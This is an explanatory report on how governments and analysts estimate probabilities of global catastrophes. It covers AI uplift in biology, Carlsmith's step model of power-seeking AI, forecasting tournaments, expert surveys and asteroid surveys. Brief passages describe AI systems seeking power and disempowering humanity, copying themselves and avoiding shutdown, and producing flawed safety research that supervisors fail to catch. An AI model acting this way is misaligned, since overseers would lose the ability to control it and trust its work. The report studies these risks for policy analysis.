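Experiments can replace a guess about one step with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work related to producing viruses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

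Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core set by 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.35.

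This result affects the second step in the table of invented numbers, the probability that a group that tries can obtain a pathogen. Multiplying that probability by 1.3 raises the central product from 0.12% to 0.15%, and using the ends of the interval instead gives 0.08% and 0.27%. The trial provides no evidence on how many groups will try, whether the authorities will stop them, or how far a disease would spread. It also covers only part of the second step, because the participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. A real group might also include trained biologists.

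The result also goes out of date quickly. Most of the trial took place before the release of GPT-5, and developers have since produced much stronger models. People are also learning to use AI better. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.35 applies to beginners with mid-2025 models, so an analyst who needs a probability for the next decade also has to forecast how much later models will help.

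The trial also provides a rare check on how well people estimate a single step. Specialists and superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The first prediction was almost twice the actual rate, and the second was five times the actual rate. Both errors are larger than the factor of 1.5 in the table.

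### Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, presented the best-known step model for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070, causing an existential catastrophe. The probabilities are his personal judgements.

| Step by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running product |
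|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
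| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four steps gives a 14% chance of AI failures that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Humanity keeps control in most of those cases. The 14% figure is relevant to official analyses because they count harm to people alive now.

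In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six steps. The original total doubles to 10.3% if each of the first five probabilities rises by just 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for instance). A reader who now considers the first step certain and changes nothing else gets 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

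Critics such as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky object to this way of reasoning, and Carlsmith discusses several ways it can mislead. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give an outcome that is sure to happen a probability of 53% if it is divided into six steps and 28% if it is divided into twelve. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated, as in the example of skilled and unskilled groups. Finally, a catastrophe might happen even if one of the steps does not.

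Carlsmith accepts the last point and calls the product a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith replies to the other points that merging steps can hide how many things must go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many steps. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because the same person had already arrived at 5% and, as Carlsmith admits, had become used to the longer version. Asking different people to estimate the two versions would be more informative.

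The estimate may also be biased in the other direction. Carlsmith says that the people he most often discusses these questions with are heavily selected for being worried about AI. The objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they are not enough to determine how large a correction it needs.

### The chance that the model is wrong

The product of a step model is the probability of a catastrophe if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes the chance that it is wrong:

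**P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)**

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. In the paper's example, a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

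Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that its background theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. The bioterrorism assessment had problems with the last two, because its model held the attackers' behaviour fixed and its mathematics contained errors. Mathematical errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. Marani and colleagues also made an error in their pandemic estimates, and correcting it more than doubled the expected time between pandemics like that of 1918.

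Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a possible flaw tends to raise an extremely small estimate, because almost any alternative is larger. For moderate probabilities, the correction can go either way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behind the central product of 0.12% is badly wrong. The overall probability rises to 0.20% if the risk in that case is 1%, and falls to 0.10% if the risk is zero. A second, independent argument for the same estimate helps, because the chance that both are flawed is lower than the chance that either one is.

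The formula corrects the baseline probability but does not estimate how much of the added risk a measure would remove. When the baseline rises to 0.20%, about half of the risk comes from routes outside the model. A measure that cuts the probability of one modelled step by 10% lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points if the model is right, and might have no effect on the other routes. Applying the 10% to the whole baseline would nearly double the estimated benefit without evidence.

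### Which hazards governments put numbers on

The UK government's latest official list of risks, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, places each risk in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), these probabilities cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. The same percentage therefore implies a higher annual rate for malicious acts. A 5% chance over two years is equivalent to 12% over five, if the rate stays constant.

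The UK government puts a future pandemic in the 5–25% band over five years, with up to half the population falling ill. This is about 1% to 5.6% a year, a range that includes Madhav and colleagues' estimate of 2–3% for a pandemic like COVID-19. The probability is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Using this scenario is sensible for planning hospital capacity, but if pandemic deaths have a fat tail, the excluded extremes could account for much of the expected loss. The lowest band is also too broad for the rarest catastrophes, because it includes both 0.1% and one-in-a-million risks.

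The UK government gives no likelihood band for AI as a whole. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually causes harm, and covers such risks with a different method in its *Chronic risks analysis*. Its science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

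The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the likelihood of six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary | Chance per decade at a constant rate |
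|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | once in about 10 million years | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | once in about 15,000 years | 0.07% |
| Global warming above 4°C | below 1% | not applicable |
| Nuclear war | published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | not applicable |
| Severe pandemic | no number | not applicable |
| AI | no number ("deeply uncertain") | not applicable |

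The hazards with the most reliable probability estimates are not the ones where an estimate would help most with spending decisions. Willis and colleagues expect the risk from volcanoes, asteroids and comets to stay constant or fall over the next decade, while the risk from the other four hazards appears to be increasing. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so only measures that limit the damage, such as evacuation plans and food reserves, could pass a benefit-cost test.

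Willis and colleagues give two reasons for leaving probabilities out. First, they argue that the six hazards arise from such different processes, and that the evidence for them differs so much, that ranking them by probability would obscure more than it clarified. This is a reasonable objection to ranking hazards, but it matters less to an agency deciding whether one measure against pandemics is worth its cost. Second, they argue that the evidence for many of these risks is too sparse. They expect that even structured elicitation, in which specialists give probabilities under a set procedure, would be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. This is a more serious difficulty, because expert judgement is often the only source of probabilities for those risks.

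## Probabilities from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers collect probabilities from people in three main ways. In an opinion survey, many people answer the same questions, each quickly and alone. In a structured elicitation, a small panel of specialists follows a set procedure that includes preparation, interviews or discussion, and a rule for combining the answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants compete for prizes, and the organisers score their forecasts against what happens. Surveys capture the widest range of opinion, while elicitations get more thought per answer. Only tournaments routinely produce a record of accuracy, and only on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored.

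Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented the Delphi method, an early procedure for eliciting expert forecasts, at RAND in the 1950s. OTexts' *The Delphi method* describes how a facilitator collects forecasts and reasons from a panel of experts, sends them a summary, and lets them revise their forecasts. The aim is consensus, but a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on energy and climate, reviewed good and bad practice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). Morgan recommends asking for numbers, because experts mean very different probabilities by words such as "likely". He advises interviewers to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, and then ask how the truth could still fall outside that range, since most people's ranges are too narrow.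 He objects to using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and to averaging experts who hold different theories of how something works. He also warns that expertise in a subject does not always help people predict it, especially when the outcome depends on human behaviour. This warning applies to engineered pandemics and AI.

### Weighting experts by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check whether experts can predict, and set it out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the shares of true answers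 in the four ranges should be close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is

**calibration = P(*χ*² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>))**

where *N* is the number of test questions, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of true answers in range *i*, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected share, and *χ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

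Suppose two experts answer 20 questions each. Four true answers fall outside the first expert's 90% ranges, two on each side, and the rest split evenly around the expert's middle values. This gives a calibration score of 0.62. Ten fall outside the second expert's ranges, again split evenly, which gives a score of 0.00014. Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Regardless of reputation, the second expert would have almost no influence on the combined answer.

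Good questions for testing experts resemble the real one. An analyst estimating how fast a new influenza strain will spread can test experts on last month's unpublished hospital admissions. There is no similar test for the chance that humans lose control of AI. Small probabilities are also hard to test. If events that an expert puts at 0.1% happen 1% of the time, the analyst needs about 300 independent forecasts of such events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one occur.

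### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the same problem for tournaments, where accuracy feedback on existential risks comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to work around this problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported the results.

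The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited experts partly from organisations that work on existential risk, so the expert sample probably leans towards people already worried about it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats these risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Good written arguments could also win prizes.

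The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more the closer they got. The method gives people a reason to think hard about questions that will not resolve for decades, but it rewards them for predicting other people's opinions, which is useful only if those opinions are informative.

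The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
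| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For each cause, "experts" means specialists in that field, and there were only about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons.

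The figures for pathogens are the weakest. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers feared a discussion of how to kill a tenth of humanity might produce dangerous ideas. They therefore kept these questions out of the tournament and asked them in separate surveys before and after it, in which respondents did not debate or give written reasons. Fourteen biological experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second, from which the figures above are taken.

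These experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. Yet the experts gave a higher probability of an engineered catastrophe by 2100 than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to catastrophe, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The later date may also explain part of the difference.

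For benefit-cost analysis, the gap between the groups is wider than the catastrophe columns suggest. If an engineered-pathogen catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people, the superforecasters' medians imply an expected death toll of 0.09% of humanity, and the experts' medians imply 1.2%. The experts' catastrophe probability is about four times as high, but their expected death toll is 13 times as high because they think a third of these catastrophes would kill nearly everyone.

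If the yearly risk were constant, the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would imply a 0.22% chance by 2030. But their median forecast for 2030 was 0.01%, about 22 times lower, and for 2050 it was 0.73%. The experts also expected most of the risk to come later, with 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. An official analysis of the next decade or two should therefore start from the forecasts for the nearer dates.

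Forecasters on the natural pathogen questions used historical records like those that Marani and colleagues and others have analysed. Most teams put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, often at 0.3–0.35%, from which several teams calculated a 20–24% chance of such a pandemic by 2100. The final medians were lower, at 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for biological experts. Most forecasters thought that modern medicine had reduced the danger, so their final estimates depended more on how much they adjusted for this than on the historical record.

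### Why discussion changed so few minds

Neither group changed its views much in four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, knowing that they would not face embarrassment for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

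Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that people could discuss such complex topics adequately in written comment threads. According to one reader's summary of the report, 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to find out whether better discussion would narrow their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks they came to understand each other's arguments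 well, but they still converged very little (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. Participants estimated the probability of each event and how it would change their minds if it happened. The answer to the best single question would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this conclusion would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

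The two groups' other forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. These forecasts used a wider definition that also included a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger will come. The long-run agreement is of little help to an official analysis, which counts benefits over a few decades, the period in which the groups disagree most.

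Karger also found that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. These hazards have little in common physically, so part of each estimate probably reflects how fragile the forecaster thinks the world is generally. An analyst who takes all the probabilities from the same panel should expect them to be too high or too low together.

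### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed far more for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that researchers worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply, and checks found no large bias from non-response.

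Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the top row, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

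Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect is modest, and the medians are rough because many people answer in round numbers.

Wording changed the researchers' answers about dates much more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. For the question about tasks, the forecasts reached 50% after 34 years when people estimated the probability for given years, but after 17 years when they named the year for a given probability.

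The researchers who answered are experts in building AI, but many have spent little time on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the reasons for their views and found that many had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. People who find the risk plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it, so this pattern does not by itself show that the higher estimates are more accurate.

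Self-selection can dominate a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University using a version of Grace and colleagues' first question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The event attracted people interested in the subject, and the survey also used slightly different wording and came more than two years later, so its result does not justify a government raising its baseline probability tenfold.

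All the 2022 and 2023 figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the panel aims to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round, in 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the original round in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question to one panel tracks changes in opinion better than comparing surveys, where the respondents and wording also change. But an analyst cannot put a forecast of AI's overall impact directly into the benefit formula, because it is not a probability of catastrophe.

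*Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* is a newer survey of 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, compared with the tournament's 13 specialists. The panel estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how much particular policies would change it, so the survey supplies both uncertain inputs.

### Answer formats and tiny probabilities

The tournament's most worrying result came from a side experiment that asked college graduates in different ways for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Grace and colleagues report that people who saw the odds of other unlikely events and answered in odds gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in the usual way.

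Lowering a probability of 5% by six orders of magnitude would make it 1 in 20 million. With the hypothetical country's other inputs unchanged, the value of removing the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population would fall from $5 trillion to $5 million. No choice of VSL or discount rate would change the value nearly as much.

The experiment does not show which format is right. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. In the tournament's public survey, the median graduate gave nuclear extinction by 2030 a 1% chance, a thousand times the superforecasters' median of 0.001%. But examples of very rare events might also push answers artificially low. The experiment changed the odds format and the examples together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. One commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested a better test, in which everyone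 sees examples and only their format varies, between odds and percentages.

An employee of the institute argued in the same discussion that experts and superforecasters should be less susceptible to the effect, because they are more used to probabilities and many had settled views beforehand. This seems right, but even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it would still be a factor of nearly a thousand. Until somebody repeats the experiment with experts, their very small probabilities deserve much less trust than their answers between 5% and 95%.

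### How accurate the forecasters have been

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects that include AI, energy and weapons. Four of the 38 are about AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
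|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off, giving these four results an average probability of 9.7% compared with the experts' 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. The same general advance in AI caused all four results, so they are not independent and count as rather less than four separate mistakes.

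Outside AI, forecasters sometimes overestimated progress instead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Such rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

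The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So far, short-run accuracy gives no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates to the experts' high ones.

Forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict others' answers, gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts. But these groups had only 16 and five people, respectively. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

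Accuracy over two or three years may not carry over to decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that accuracy declined faster over time on topics where expertise had not improved shorter-range forecasts. Expertise improved forecasts of whether Iran would get a nuclear weapon but not of whether there would be a nuclear war, and the second question is more like the ones that matter for catastrophes.

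### Speed and danger are separate questions

It would be easy to conclude that superforecasters, having underestimated AI's progress, must also have underestimated its danger. Leaving aside harm from less advanced systems, the probability has two parts:

**P(catastrophe by a date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given advanced AI)**

Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise the first part, but it is much weaker evidence about the second, because many of the tournament's arguments for low risk had nothing to do with speed. Some forecasters pointed to the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and others expected humans to defend themselves or governments to regulate AI successfully.

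The tournament's follow-up survey can be used to estimate how much the expected speed of AI development affects extinction forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transforms the economy as much, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These medians cover only people who answered the follow-up, and the conditional question was about extinction from any cause. A superforecaster who becomes certain of early AI should therefore multiply the original estimate by about four at most, and would still be below the experts' original 2%. The sceptics in the later study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so they had almost no room to raise that estimate.

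The two parts are partly dependent on each other. Rapid progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, which several tournament teams gave as a reason for concern. A forecaster who was badly wrong about what AI could do by 2025 may also have a poor understanding of what it could do later. Both are reasons to raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat further, but the record of benchmark scores is not enough to determine how far.

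### Combining the estimates

Analysts usually need to combine a set of probabilities into a single number. They can use the median, the mean, or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The table shows the combined estimates and how they change if one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

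| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 1% | 7.2% | 0.74% |
| Lowest falls to 0.00001% | 1% | 7.2% | 0.19% |
| Highest rises to 60% | 1% | 13.2% | 0.95% |

In the hypothetical country, a $1 billion programme would remove 0.1% of the baseline risk. With the original five estimates, it would break even at the median (a benefit of $1 billion), pass easily at the mean ($7.2 billion) and fail at the geometric mean of odds ($740 million).

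The mean is the natural choice if one of the experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. Because the benefit is proportional to the probability, using the mean probability gives the same answer as averaging the benefits calculated from each expert's estimate. However, one high estimate can dominate the mean. In Grace and colleagues' survey, high estimates raise the mean to more than three times the median.

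The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts share similar evidence and differ mainly through errors that multiply, such as those in a chain of steps. But it is very sensitive to tiny estimates, which answer formats distort most, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. The median resists extreme answers in both directions, and the Forecasting Research Institute mainly reports medians. In the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is good evidence for using medians on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence for using them on catastrophes, where a minority with high estimates could be the only people who have seen the danger.

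A formula can't settle a disagreement between people who have different models of the world. The concerned group's estimate is 25% and the sceptics' is 0.1%. The mean of the two is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8%, but neither group believes either number. In such cases, Morgan advises running the analysis separately with each view to see whether the decision changes.

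## Evidence on how much spending reduces risk

The effect of spending on catastrophe risk is usually harder to estimate than the baseline probability, because it depends on comparing what happens with the spending to what would happen without it, and only one of these can be observed. Two forecasters can agree that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this decade and still disagree about how much $1 billion would change that chance. If a government makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the screening prevented one.

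New money can also displace old money. Suppose a government puts $100 million into vaccine research, and a foundation that was funding the same research responds by moving its $60 million elsewhere. Vaccine research gains only $40 million. An analyst who credits the government with the effect of $100 million overstates the gain to vaccine research by a factor of 2.5, although the foundation's money may do some good in its new use. Similarly, a new safety programme that hires its researchers from an existing one displaces some of the existing programme's work.

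Some measures also create risks. Research on dangerous pathogens can help vaccine developers but can also cause a laboratory accident. A safety programme can do harm by making people overconfident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this danger in plans to use AI systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended. Much of that research consists of loosely defined tasks that are hard to check. Even without attempting sabotage, the AI systems could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice.

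Whether research on detecting dangerous AI systems lowers the risk depends on what developers would have done without it. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the research detects three quarters of dangerous systems. A developer who releases the system unless the research detects a danger has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system. The research therefore lowers the risk by 15 percentage points if the developer would otherwise have released the system unchecked, but raises it by 5 points if the developer would otherwise have held the system back.

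### Asteroid surveys

Asteroid surveys are probably the best-measured case of spending to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the path of a known asteroid for about a century ahead, so nearly all the risk over that period comes from undiscovered asteroids. Suppose 1,000 undiscovered asteroids each have a 1 in a million chance of hitting Earth this century, for a total risk of 0.1%. If a survey finds 900 of them and shows that none is on a collision course, the remaining risk is 0.01%.

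The survey in this example had an expected benefit, even though it has not moved any asteroid or saved anyone, because before it began there was a 0.09% chance that one of those 900 asteroids was heading for Earth. The survey would have found such an asteroid early enough for someone to try to deflect it.

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) used this reasoning to decide whether to search for asteroids smaller than a kilometre across. The study team estimated how many asteroids of each size exist, how often they hit Earth and how much damage they do. It then simulated how many of them 29 different search systems would find, allowing for weather and the brightness of the sky. For each size of asteroid, the yearly benefit has two parts:

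**benefit of cataloguing = *C* × (*h*<sub>P</sub> + *h*<sub>I</sub>)**

**benefit of warning = *W* × (1 − *C*) × *h*<sub>P</sub>**

*C* is the share of asteroids of that size that astronomers have found. *h*<sub>P</sub> is the expected yearly loss from deaths, and *h*<sub>I</sub> is the expected yearly loss from property damage. *W* is the chance of spotting an undiscovered asteroid on its final approach, days to months before it hits. The benefit of warning excludes property because people can evacuate in that time but cannot move buildings.

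The formula for cataloguing counts the whole loss from every asteroid a survey finds as a benefit of the survey. It assumes that someone would successfully deflect any asteroid on a collision course, and it leaves out the cost of deflection. If deflection worked only half the time, this benefit could fall by almost half, though evacuations would still save some people.

*Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis for NASA with better asteroid data and a new damage model.

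| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties a year from undiscovered asteroids, before the new survey | about 300 (in 2008) | about 180 (in 2023) |
| After the new survey | under 30 | under 80 |
| Cost of the survey | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Length of the survey | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |
| Share of the initial risk from tsunamis | 53% | about 1% |
| Share from global climatic effects | 30% | 95% |

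Stokes and colleagues estimate that potentially hazardous asteroids would cause an average of about 2,500 casualties a year if none had been located. Existing surveys were on course to reduce that to 180 by 2023, a 93% reduction. Stokes and colleagues value the remaining risk at about $757 million a year. Preventing 100 of the 180 expected casualties would therefore be worth roughly $420 million a year, and a completed survey would recover its cost in two to five years.

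Even here, the tsunami estimate was badly wrong. NASA's 2003 figures imply about 160 casualties a year from tsunamis caused by undiscovered asteroids, while the 2017 model gives about three a year for all asteroids, including the known ones. The true gap is smaller, because the 2003 casualty figure was partly a proxy for property damage. Both studies still concluded that a survey should find 90% of the hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres, and that its benefits would exceed its costs.

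How much asteroid surveys reduce risk also depends on the threshold for a catastrophe. Stokes and colleagues found that surveys barely change the yearly chance of an impact with at least 10,000 casualties, because smaller asteroids cause most of those impacts and are hard to find. For impacts with at least a million casualties, the chance is about a hundred times lower after the new survey than if astronomers had found nothing. An analyst who measured the effect on all deadly impacts would conclude that surveys achieve very little.

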